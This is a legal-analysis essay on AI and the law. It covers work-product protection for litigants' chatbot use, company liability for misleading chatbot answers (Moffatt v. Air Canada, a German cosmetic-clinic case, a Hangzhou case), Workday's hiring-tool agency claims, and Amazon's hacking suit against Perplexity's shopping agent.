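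The doctrine goes back to *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), in which the Supreme Court reasoned that people need some privacy from their opponents to prepare a case properly. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(b)(3)(A) now protects documents "prepared in anticipation of litigation or for trial by or for another party" or that party's representative, including its attorney, insurer, consultant or agent. Before 1970 some courts protected only lawyers' papers, so the drafters added the reference to parties.

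The other side can still obtain such documents if it has a substantial need for them and cannot get the equivalent without undue hardship. A party might meet that test if its opponent had the only notes of an interview with a witness who has since died. Rule 26(b)(3)(B) gives stronger protection to the opinions and legal theories of "a party's attorney or other representative".

In criminal cases, Rule 16(b)(2)(A) exempts from discovery "reports, memoranda, or other documents made by the defendant", or by the defendant's lawyer or agent, during the investigation or defence of the case. Roth and Wexler point out that this rule has no exception for substantial need. But the rule limits only discovery, not search warrants, so it did not help Heppner.

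### Why work product is harder to lose

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential conversations between client and lawyer, so a client who voluntarily repeats one to an outsider usually loses the privilege. Work-product protection exists to keep a litigant's preparation from the opponent, so a litigant waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary, or in a way that makes an adversary substantially more likely to get it. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., drew this distinction in *United States v. AT&T* (1980).

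Suppose a woman who is suing her former employer shows her sister a list of weak points in her case. If the list repeats her lawyer's advice, she has probably waived attorney-client privilege for that advice. But she has not waived work-product protection for the list unless her sister is likely to pass it to the employer.

### Litigants without lawyers

Sohyon Warner sued her former employer, Gilbarco, for discrimination and retaliation, and represented herself. Gilbarco demanded all documents and information about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, and argued that using ChatGPT had waived any protection. According to *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom*, Warner replied that she had used ChatGPT as a "drafting tool". Magistrate Judge Patti, of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, refused Gilbarco's demand on 10 February 2026, the same day Rakoff ruled against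 Heppner.

Patti's remark that such programs "are tools, not persons" was one of several reasons for his ruling, and he could have reached the same result without it. He first held that Gilbarco had filed its motion too late, 18 days after discovery closed. In the alternative, he held that Rule 26(b)(3) protected the material and that the material was irrelevant or at least not worth the burden of producing. He explained that disclosure waives work-product protection only if it reaches an adversary or is likely to, and then added that programs like ChatGPT are tools, "even if they may have administrators somewhere in the background". In the same order, Patti also protected Gilbarco's preparation by letting it withhold two internal investigation reports that Warner wanted.

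The US District Court for the District of Colorado gave fuller reasoning in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.* (2026). Archie Morgan was also representing himself in a discrimination suit against a former employer, V2X. V2X feared that he had put its confidential documents into an AI system. It asked the court to make him name the system and to tighten the protective order, which restricts what each side may do with the other's confidential material.

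On 30 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Maritza Dominguez Braswell held that Rule 26(b)(3) could protect Morgan's use of AI. The judge distinguished *Heppner* partly because it was a criminal case, but that is not very persuasive, since the criminal rule also covers documents made by the defendant. The judge also reasoned, more persuasively, that Heppner had acted apart from his lawyers, whereas a litigant without a lawyer is both party and advocate.

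On waiver, Judge Dominguez Braswell accepted that using AI "technically discloses information to a third party", but thought the information highly unlikely to reach an adversary unless a court compelled it. The opinion compares chatbots with email, which also passes through other companies' systems without its users giving up all privacy. This reasoning does not depend on classifying the chatbot as a tool. Roth and Wexler caution that this part of the ruling was arguably unnecessary to the decision, because V2X had asked only for the name of the AI system.

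Other courts have relied on it anyway. In *Tym v. Cerno*, decided by a federal court in New Mexico on 22 April 2026, the defendants sought a self-represented plaintiff's exchanges with generative AI, according to Charlotin's database of such rulings. The court adopted the reasoning in *Morgan* and said that work-product protection would cover any exchanges the plaintiff had used to prepare his filings. But Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* quotes the court as adopting that reasoning "at this time and for this case only".

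The plaintiffs in *Assini v Hayward* (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI for the prompts, uploads and answers that a self-represented defendant, John Recchio, had used to draft his filings and his messages to them. They also sought every exchange that mentioned them, the lending company at the centre of the dispute, or the claims in the case. Justice Rhonda Fischer of the Supreme Court, Nassau County, a New York trial court, quashed the subpoena on 4 June 2026.

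New York's rule protects only material prepared "solely" for litigation, and the person claiming protection has to prove that it was. Fischer's opinion states this test, describes *Heppner* and *Morgan*, and finds *Morgan* persuasive, but it does not apply the test to Recchio's prompts. It therefore gives little guidance about a conversation with two purposes, such as one in which a business owner asks how to answer a lawsuit and how to refinance a loan.

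### An executive who had lawyers

Kris Tate, an executive at Tate Group Automotive, was in a position closer to Heppner's. The company had lawyers in a commercial dispute in Texas, but Tate discussed the case with ChatGPT without their direction. The company withheld the conversations, and the defendants asked the court to order their release. Judge Grant Dorfman of the Texas Business Court read them privately. On 3 June 2026 he let the company withhold most of them but ordered it to hand over certain pages that were not work product.

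Dorfman disagreed with *Heppner* and relied on Texas Rule 192.5, which protects material prepared by or for a party in anticipation of litigation. Minerva26's *Your Protective Order Wasn't Written for ChatGPT* (2026) attributes the result to the word "party" in that rule and warns lawyers not to rely on the case in federal court. The warning is sensible because Dorfman was applying Texas law, but the word "party" doesn't explain the result, since the federal rule also covers material prepared "by or for another party". Schwegmann and Barnes are right that the judges read similar words differently.

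Dorfman's decision is a non-final minute entry, so either side could still file a formal motion for a definitive ruling. The other decisions are not much more secure. Baker Donelson counts at least eight opinions on AI and discovery in about four months, none binding outside the court that issued it. No federal appeals court had ruled by 28 July, when Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) surveyed the cases.

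### The Upper Tribunal's remark in *Munir*

The UK's Upper Tribunal took a much stricter view in *Munir v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, an immigration case dated 17 November 2025. It observed that putting client letters or Home Office decisions into "an open source AI tool, such as ChatGPT" places the information "on the internet in the public domain". It thought a lawyer who does this breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. Law Gazette explains that "open source" here means a public consumer tool, not software with published code. The tribunal thought closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot did not carry the same risk.

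The remark does not directly contradict the American cases, because it concerned privilege and what lawyers do with their clients' papers. The wording quoted by Osborne Clarke also shows that it was an observation, not a ruling on whether anyone had lost privilege. Still, if typing something into ChatGPT did make it public, an adversary could read it, and American work-product protection would probably be lost as well.

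The remark is inaccurate about the technology. A prompt goes to a company's servers, not to a web page that anyone can read. The company might train a model on it or share it with others, which puts confidentiality at risk, but much less than publication would. Fields, in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?*, argues that lawyers should read *Munir* in light of what happens to an uploaded document.

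The tribunal's conclusion about waiver would also be surprising in the United States, where the privilege belongs to the client. Roth and Wexler note that the privilege generally survives when a lawyer discloses something without the client's permission.

### Replacing the chatbot with a human consultant

The tribunal treated ChatGPT and Copilot differently although both are tools, which suggests that calling a chatbot a tool does little to determine whether using it discloses work product. One way to test this is to replace the chatbot with a person. Suppose an insurer sues the pharmacist and she represents herself, but instead of asking a chatbot to organise her notes, she hires a retired claims adjuster. He promises in writing to keep everything secret, turns her notes into a timeline and lists the weaknesses in the insurer's case.

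A litigant who gives her notes to the adjuster should get the same result as Warner, even though the adjuster is a person. Rule 26(b)(3) mentions consultants, so the timeline he writes is material prepared "for" her. Giving him the notes does not waive the protection, because he is not her adversary and is unlikely to help one. A court can therefore protect a litigant who uses a chatbot without deciding that the chatbot is a tool.

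Calling the chatbot a tool would not be enough either. If the pharmacist posted her notes on a public internet forum and asked for advice, she would also be using software, but the insurer could read the post. Whether she has disclosed her work product depends on who is likely to see it afterwards. With a chatbot, that means the provider's staff, whom Patti called the "administrators", and anyone the provider shares it with.

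The provider's promises therefore matter more than the nature of the program. Using a business service whose terms forbid training on users' data or disclosing it is much like sharing material with the adjuster. Using a chatbot under the policy in *Heppner*, which gave the provider broad rights to disclose data, is more like hiring a consultant who has promised very little confidentiality. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) predicts that disputes over waiver will mainly concern providers' confidentiality terms.

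Schwegmann and Barnes reply that email and cloud-storage companies have similar terms, so if such terms were enough for waiver, almost nothing prepared on a computer would remain protected. This is a good answer for work product, because a company's right to disclose material does not make disclosure to an opponent likely. An opponent would have a better argument if it could show that a provider regularly volunteers users' conversations to the other side in lawsuits. The possibility of a subpoena should not count, since the court deciding whether to enforce the subpoena can also decide whether the material is protected.

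Calling the chatbot a tool could even hurt the pharmacist. The adjuster's list of weaknesses might get the stronger protection for a representative's opinions, because the rule treats a consultant as a representative. A chatbot's version of that list would be her own material if the chatbot is only a tool. Dominguez Braswell read the rule as giving a party's own opinions only the ordinary protection, which the insurer could overcome by showing substantial need. Courts are divided, though, and some give self-represented litigants the stronger protection.

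The problem is smaller when a lawyer writes the prompts. *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic*, a copyright case, describes a 2024 ruling in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* that ChatGPT prompts written by lawyers were opinion work product because they revealed the lawyers' thinking about how to question the program.

### What litigants still have to reveal

Morgan had to tell V2X within ten days which AI platforms he had used with its confidential information. He had argued that the choice of software would reveal his strategy, but he could not explain how.

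Dorfman went further and ordered Tate Group to list every document from discovery that it had given to ChatGPT, by Bates number (the serial number on each page that lawyers exchange). Minerva26 notes that opponents can also learn from such a list which documents a party considered important. This is a real drawback because a federal appeals court held in *Sporck v. Peil* (1985) that a lawyer's selection of a few documents from thousands was itself work product. A court could reduce the problem by limiting the list to confidential documents, which would be enough to check whether the party had obeyed the protective order.

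A litigant can keep work-product protection and still breach a protective order. Such an order typically bars sharing confidential material with anyone except certain people, such as lawyers, experts and court staff, even if the recipient is not an adversary. Pasting the other side's trade secrets into ChatGPT may therefore be a breach. Dorfman left open whether Tate had committed one. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' Public AI Bans During Discovery Zero in on Privacy Risk* describes the consequences of breaching an AI-related order as unsettled.

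The amended order in *Morgan* allows the parties to put confidential information into an AI system only if the provider's contract prohibits it from training on the information or sharing it beyond what the service requires, and requires it to delete the information on request. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that this rules out most free or cheap tools and puts people without lawyers at a disadvantage. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a federal court in Kansas barred the parties from uploading any discovery material to open AI tools, even if it was not confidential. One reason was that nobody can retrieve data once a model has trained on it.

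Expert witnesses have less protection, because the other side is entitled to test how they reached their opinions. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered an environmental group to disclose AI prompts that its expert, Naomi Oreskes, had used to narrow down the defendants' documents. According to Charlotin, the group could instead certify, after a diligent search, that no prompts existed. Mayer Brown believes the order of 18 May was the first of its kind from a federal court (*Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts*, 2026). The order was still on hold in late July while the district judge considered the group's objection.

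Courts also control the use of AI during testimony. In *Jones v. Delta Air Lines*, a self-represented plaintiff had ChatGPT open while she answered questions under oath. She would not say whether she was typing into it, and claimed attorney-client privilege although she had no attorney. The court ordered her to answer without help from any AI platform or anyone else.

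## Who answers for what a chatbot tells a customer

A customer who asks a company's chatbot about a refund may lose money by believing its answer. The best-known case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to another page, where Air Canada stated that it did not accept such requests after travel.

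Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for C$794.98 and, a few days later, one back to Vancouver for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had told Moffatt by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that they had discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied for the fare on 17 November, well within the 90 days. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link.

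Moffatt claimed C$880. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". The words "separate legal entity" are his paraphrase, although people often quote them as the airline's own argument. The airline's actual argument would have failed even if a human employee had given the information, since a company is generally liable for what its representatives tell customers in the course of their work.

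Rivers treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss. The duty arose because Air Canada was selling a service to a consumer. The statement contradicted the airline's policy. Relying on the statement was reasonable because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is accurate and another is not.

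On the chatbot's status, Rivers wrote only that it was "just a part of Air Canada's website", and that it made no difference whether information came from a static page or a chatbot. The false statement was therefore Air Canada's own, and so was the carelessness, because the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". Rivers did not need to decide whether software can be an agent, or to find the chatbot at fault and then hold the company liable for that fault. In Seng and Tan's terms, Air Canada had used an instrument to make a misleading statement.

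The finding of carelessness is the weakest part of the decision. Air Canada offered no evidence about what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it. Rivers relied on the airline's failure to explain why its other page was more trustworthy, or why customers should have to check one page against another. These are good reasons to say that Moffatt could trust the chatbot, but they do not identify anything Air Canada should have done differently. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be holding companies strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell customers. That fairly describes the result in Moffatt's case, but the legal test was still negligence, and an airline that had produced good testing records might have won.

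Rivers added taxes and charges to the C$380 fares and awarded Moffatt C$650.88, the difference between that total and the price Moffatt had paid. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

### The same facts under apparent authority

Moffatt might also have won under agency law, if a court were willing to apply apparent authority to software. Apparent authority depends on the company's own conduct, and Air Canada put the chatbot on its website and let it answer questions about fares and refunds. If an employee had answered those questions in the same chat window, a customer could reasonably have assumed that the employee was allowed to explain refunds. Air Canada would then have been bound by the 90-day rule, even though it had never authorised it.

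The Restatement does not count software as an agent, so a court would have to extend the doctrine of apparent authority by analogy. The extension would be fairly modest, because the doctrine protects a customer's belief about the company, and that belief can be just as reasonable when the company chooses to answer through software.

Air Canada's best argument would be that the chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it. A customer who had read that page before booking could hardly claim to have been misled. But Moffatt was like a traveller who gets an answer from a clerk at the ticket counter and doesn't then read the brochure the clerk hands over. Most courts would probably call that reasonable. The content of the answer also matters. Airline help desks deal every day with requests like a partial refund through an existing form. If the chatbot had promised free flights for life,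 no sensible customer would have thought the airline had authorized it to do so.

### A careful company whose chatbot still errs

Suppose another airline tests its chatbot on thousands of questions about fares, has staff review a sample of its answers every week, and corrects mistakes promptly. The chatbot still invents a 90-day refund for one customer. If she sues for negligent misrepresentation, she may well lose, because the airline took reasonable care. That care is irrelevant under apparent authority. She only has to show that the airline led her to believe the chatbot could speak for it on refunds, and that her belief was reasonable. The same rule applied to the employer whose sales representative gave a 10 percent discount against instructions.

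The amount a customer recovers may also differ between negligent misrepresentation and apparent authority. Damages for negligent misrepresentation are meant to put her where she would have been if nobody had made the false statement. Moffatt could apparently have got the bereavement fare by asking before the flight, so the two approaches would have led to much the same sum in that case. But if a chatbot invents a student discount the airline has never offered, a student who would have bought the ticket anyway has lost nothing by believing it and gets no damages in negligence. Under apparent authority, she could claim the discount, provided the exchange formed part of a contract.

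Negligence fits better when the chatbot gets a fact wrong than when it makes a promise. If an airline's chatbot tells a passenger that she doesn't need a visa, and border officials send her home, a court has no promise to enforce, so she has to show that somebody was careless. As with the well-tested delivery robot, that has to be the company itself, and she will probably lose if the airline was careful.

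### How much *Moffatt* counts for

*Moffatt* is much more famous than its legal weight justifies. The tribunal is an online body that resolves certain claims worth up to C$5,000, according to AHBL's *Recent Aviation Decisions from the British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal*. Rivers decided the case on written submissions, without a hearing, and could accept evidence a court would exclude. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Moffatt could enforce the order like a court judgment, but courts do not have to follow the tribunal's reasoning. The province's Supreme Court can review the tribunal's decisions, and in *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025) it dealt with an application to review a different airline decision.

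The itemised fares, taxes and charges in the decision imply damages of C$670.88, but two addition errors seem to have cost Moffatt C$20. This suggests that the decision was written quickly.

The decision is useful mainly because its reasoning is simple and easy for other courts to adopt. Courts in Germany and China have since ruled on similar arguments.

### The cosmetic doctors in Hamm

Two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick run Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments. In April 2025, the chatbot on its website told a user that both doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery and offered to book an appointment. Neither had completed the specialist training. A consumer association sued under the German law against unfair competition, which prohibits misleading commercial practices.

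Aesthetify replied that the chatbot's answers were not the company's own conduct. It said the chatbot worked autonomously, and that an outside firm had built it and trained it only on accurate material from the company's website.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on 12 May 2026. It held that the chatbot was a technical means by which the company communicated with potential patients, and compared it to a program, considered by Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2021, that assembled contracts from customers' answers. The judges accepted that nobody at Aesthetify had decided on any particular answer, but found that the company had decided to use the chatbot and had enough control over it. After the complaint, Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers by instructing the chatbot to reply neutrally and adding a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist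 doctor. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that, under the court's reasoning, the company would have been liable even if it had trained the chatbot only on correct data.

The association did not have to prove that Aesthetify had been careless, because it wanted only an order to stop the false statements and €260 for its warning letter. This undermines the idea that only agency law can hold a careful company responsible. Once a court treats a chatbot's words as the company's own, whether care is a defence depends on the claim. It is a defence to negligence, but not to a request for an order against misleading advertising. A patient who wanted damages for a botched treatment might still have to prove fault.

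The court added that Aesthetify would also have lost under a standard of care, because it was obvious that someone considering cosmetic surgery might ask about the doctors' qualifications. It left open what should happen when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question. The ruling was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

In the same month, DLA Piper knew of no similar decision in the United States. But California had already passed a statute, AB 316, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil suit that the system caused the harm autonomously. The statute rules out the argument that Rivers thought Air Canada was making. It does not appear to help a plaintiff who must prove carelessness but cannot, and defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

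### A promise of 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in December 2025. A user named Liang had asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and its answer described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, its replies defended the answer, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

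The court dismissed the claim. It held that the chatbot was not the developer's agent, representative or messenger, and that there was no evidence that the developer had used it to convey an intention to pay compensation, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). Sixth Tone adds that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf.

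A lack of authorisation would not defeat a claim based on apparent authority, so the court's finding on reliance matters more. The court held that Liang could not reasonably treat the output of such a system as a binding commitment by the developer. This seems right, and an American court applying apparent authority would probably agree. The developer offered a program that generates text on any subject, and it had done nothing to suggest that the program could award money. Air Canada, by contrast, offered a chatbot to answer questions about the airline.

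The court also rejected the claim that the developer was liable for the false information. It required proof of fault, and found that the developer had taken the usual technical measures to improve accuracy and had warned users about errors. Liang had not shown any actual loss either. The court said it would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. Neither side appealed.

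### What a disclaimer changes

Rivers did not mention any disclaimer on Air Canada's chatbot. A notice could have helped the airline by making it less reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the answer and by telling customers that the chatbot had no power to commit the airline. A notice saying "This assistant cannot approve refunds", displayed beside the answer, would probably defeat a claim of apparent authority over refunds. A general warning that AI can make mistakes is much weaker, because the company is still inviting customers to use the chatbot instead of calling its staff.

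In Hangzhou, the developer had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and the court counted them in the developer's favour. The German courts were less willing to accept that users should know better. Aesthetify argued that the public knows chatbots are unreliable and checks what they say. The Hamm court replied that many people trust a computer's answer more than a human's, and that Aesthetify would hardly have installed the chatbot if it had expected patients to distrust it.

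A regional court in Munich took a similar line on 28 May 2026 in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were two publishing companies, not customers. Google's summaries had wrongly connected them with subscription scams and unrelated firms, though none of the linked pages did so. German courts have long treated conventional search engines as only indirectly responsible for the content they display (Vetrugno, 2026, *A German Ruling on AI Overviews*). The Munich court held Google directly responsible because its AI had composed new statements, and it granted an interim injunction.

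Google argued that users could follow the links and check. The court compared these users to people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher is liable for a false headline that makes sense on its own, even if a reader could find the truth by reading further. The same reasoning would have defeated Air Canada's argument about its link.

A company might also try to exclude liability in its contract with the customer. Air Canada said its tariff, the standard terms for its tickets, contained such a defence, but it never gave the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers therefore rejected the defence without deciding whether such a term could protect an airline from its chatbot's mistakes.

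## Whether an AI system carries its user's or client's authority

Air Canada was held responsible for a chatbot on its own website. It is harder to decide who is responsible when one company makes the software and somebody else uses it. In two American lawsuits, the plaintiff claims that the maker itself acted, and the maker responds that it only supplied a tool. A job applicant named Mobley claims that the software company Workday acted as the agent of the employers who rejected him. Amazon claims that the AI company Perplexity accessed Amazon's online store without permission through a shopping assistant. So far, this defense has failed for Workday and mostly worked for Perplexity.

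### A vendor that screens job applicants

Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools and received no offers, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The rejections often came within minutes, and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened his file (Chang 2026, *Stanford Law Review Online*). In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

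Federal laws against hiring discrimination mainly bind employers, and Mobley had not applied to work for Workday. He therefore argued that Workday was an employment agency or, failing that, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, then filed a brief supporting him, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes.

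On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the employment-agency theory but let the case proceed on the agent theory. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to the company their traditional job of rejecting or advancing candidates. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she relied heavily on how much decision-making the software did. The discrimination statutes on race and sex, age, and disability define "employer" to include an employer's agent, so Workday could be directly liable under all of them, as Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains.

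In *Mobley*, the agent is Workday, not its program, so the ruling is not authority for the view that software can be a legal agent. The Restatement's objections to software agents do not apply to Workday, because it is a company that agreed to do a job for its customers and an applicant can sue it. Likewise, if an employer had paid a recruitment consultant to sort applications and he had rejected everyone over forty, the consultant would have been the agent, whatever software he used.

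Agency usually makes a principal responsible for what an agent does. Here it instead extends the employers' duty to the company that screens applicants for them. The employers still have that duty when they delegate the work. A Connecticut statute that took effect on 1 October 2026 makes this explicit by barring employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

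Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those for disparate impact to proceed. A hiring practice has a disparate impact if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without enough justification, even if nobody meant it to. The plaintiffs can therefore win without proving that anyone at Workday, or the software itself, intended to discriminate.

Workday still calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings of 10 November 2026, which describe three features. One compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants whom a recruiter might contact. Each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.

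This argument has some force for an employer whose recruiters read every application and only glance at a score. That employer has delegated very little, so Workday looks more like the seller of a filing system. But the argument does not help Workday with employers who let the software reject applications that no one has read. The customers' control over the settings does not count against agency either, because a principal's right to control the agent is part of the definition of agency.

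The 2024 ruling assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, and no court has yet found that Workday was an agent or that its software discriminated. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action on the age claim, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. Workday then argued, as two federal appeals courts have held, that the age statute does not protect job applicants from disparate impact, but HR Dive reports that the age claims survived. In its November filings, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective and not to allow wider class actions over race, sex, age and disability, which it says could cover millions of applicants. According to Mills, the hearing on breaking up the collective is set for 9 March 2027.

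### A customer's permission and a shop's permission

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI agent called the Assistant. The law firm WSGR, drawing on the court's description, explains that the Assistant takes screenshots of Amazon pages loaded in the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, which the Assistant carries out in the browser. It can work inside the user's password-protected Amazon account, including at checkout.

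Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity released the browser anyway. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), it also chose not to use a "user-agent string", a line of identifying text that would have let Amazon detect when the Assistant was active and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025.

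Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation given, and obtain information from it. A company that suffers at least $5,000 in losses within a year can also sue. Amazon therefore had to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers and that Perplexity lacked authorisation.

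The argument for Perplexity on authorisation was that Amazon's customers may enter their own accounts and had asked the Assistant to do so for them. But a customer's own permission to enter does not include the power to let in someone the store has barred. If a woman with an account at a department store sends a barred assistant to buy a coat, she can authorise him to choose it and charge it to her account, but she cannot authorise him to enter, because the store decides whom to admit.

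The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had applied the same reasoning to computers in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power ran a rival social network and used Facebook accounts with their owners' consent. The court held that after Facebook told Power to stop, Power needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied that rule to AI agents.

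On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the Northern District of California found that Amazon had not authorised Comet's access, whatever permission the customers had given, and temporarily barred the Assistant from the store (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). In her view, users' permission does not automatically extend to the AI company.

### Who entered Amazon's store

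When the Ninth Circuit heard Perplexity's appeal in June, Judge Eric Tung said that perhaps "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

The court took a different view on 4 August 2026 and lifted Chesney's order. Judge Milan Smith wrote that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's; only the browser on the user's computer did. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and Smith called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". He therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

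This is as if the woman entered the department store herself with a camera on her coat, while the barred assistant sat at home and told her what to pick up. He would not have entered the store. The comparison slightly favours Perplexity, because a Comet user does not carry out each step herself. A closer comparison may be that she sends in a motorised trolley and the barred man steers it from home. It is then much less clear whether he has entered the store. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that the court left open whether a company's control over its agent could amount to entry on different facts.

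The court decided that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all, so it never reached the question of authorisation, including whether AI agents inherit their users' permission. It also did not overrule *Power Ventures*, so a company that does access a site's computers may still need the owner's permission.

The judges also resolved doubts about the Act's meaning against liability because it is a criminal statute. They feared that if Perplexity were an intruder, its customers could be guilty of helping it. But law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), asks whether Amazon could now bring its claims against those customers, since the court has identified them as the people who entered.

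A hacking claim looks weak against a customer who uses a forbidden tool in her own Amazon account. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to search. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, although he had broken his department's rules on what he could search it for. The customer is in a similar position because she may enter the account but breaks a rule on how she uses it.

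### Where the software runs

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning depends heavily on Comet running on the user's computer, but many AI agents run elsewhere. Wu's example is OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses its own virtual computer. If two customers asked two agents to buy the same charger, one running on the customer's computer and the other on its maker's servers, only the second might expose its maker to a hacking claim. WSGR already advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their agents visit. That may be sensible legal advice, but an engineering choice the customer never sees is a poor test of whether someone gained unauthorized access.

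Wu proposes that courts presume an AI company shares its user's permission while its agent carries out her request. The company would lose that protection once it used the visit for its own purposes, for instance by copying product data for another service. Wu bases this on the rule that an agent's authority covers only what the principal wants done and the steps necessary or incidental to it. The company, not the program, would hold or exceed that authority.

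The test works well for agents on remote servers, but the barred assistant was also running the woman's errand, and the store could still keep him out. Wu relies on *Van Buren* to reply that Amazon objects to the customer's choice of tool, not to her presence. This is a persuasive reason not to treat the visit as hacking, but it doesn't oblige Amazon to admit the tool. Wu accepts that websites may block agents or close the accounts of customers who use them.

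Deciding whom an agent is acting for may also be difficult. If it buys the charger the customer wanted, but from a seller that pays the AI company for the sale, it has served both the customer and the company. Wu would make the website prove that a particular visit served the company's interests. Because the website does not receive the customer's request, it would have to rely on its own server records and on documents obtained in the lawsuit.

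### The dispute moves to contract

The Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" and did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. It added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. On 10 September the court refused to reconsider the case, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

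Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, the complaint also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The August ruling relied on the evidence then available about how Comet works, so new evidence could change the outcome.

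Around the same time, Amazon blocked Muse, an AI assistant made by Meta, and shoppers saw a message that an unauthorised AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". The wording shows why a contract claim against an agent's maker is weak. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* says the conditions on AI agents are addressed to Amazon's users, not to companies like Perplexity. The people most clearly in breach are therefore customers whom Amazon wants to keep, and Wu found nothing in the court record to suggest that it had closed any of their accounts. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had itself accepted the terms, or find another claim, such as wrongful interference with the customers' contracts.

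### Executive Order 14409

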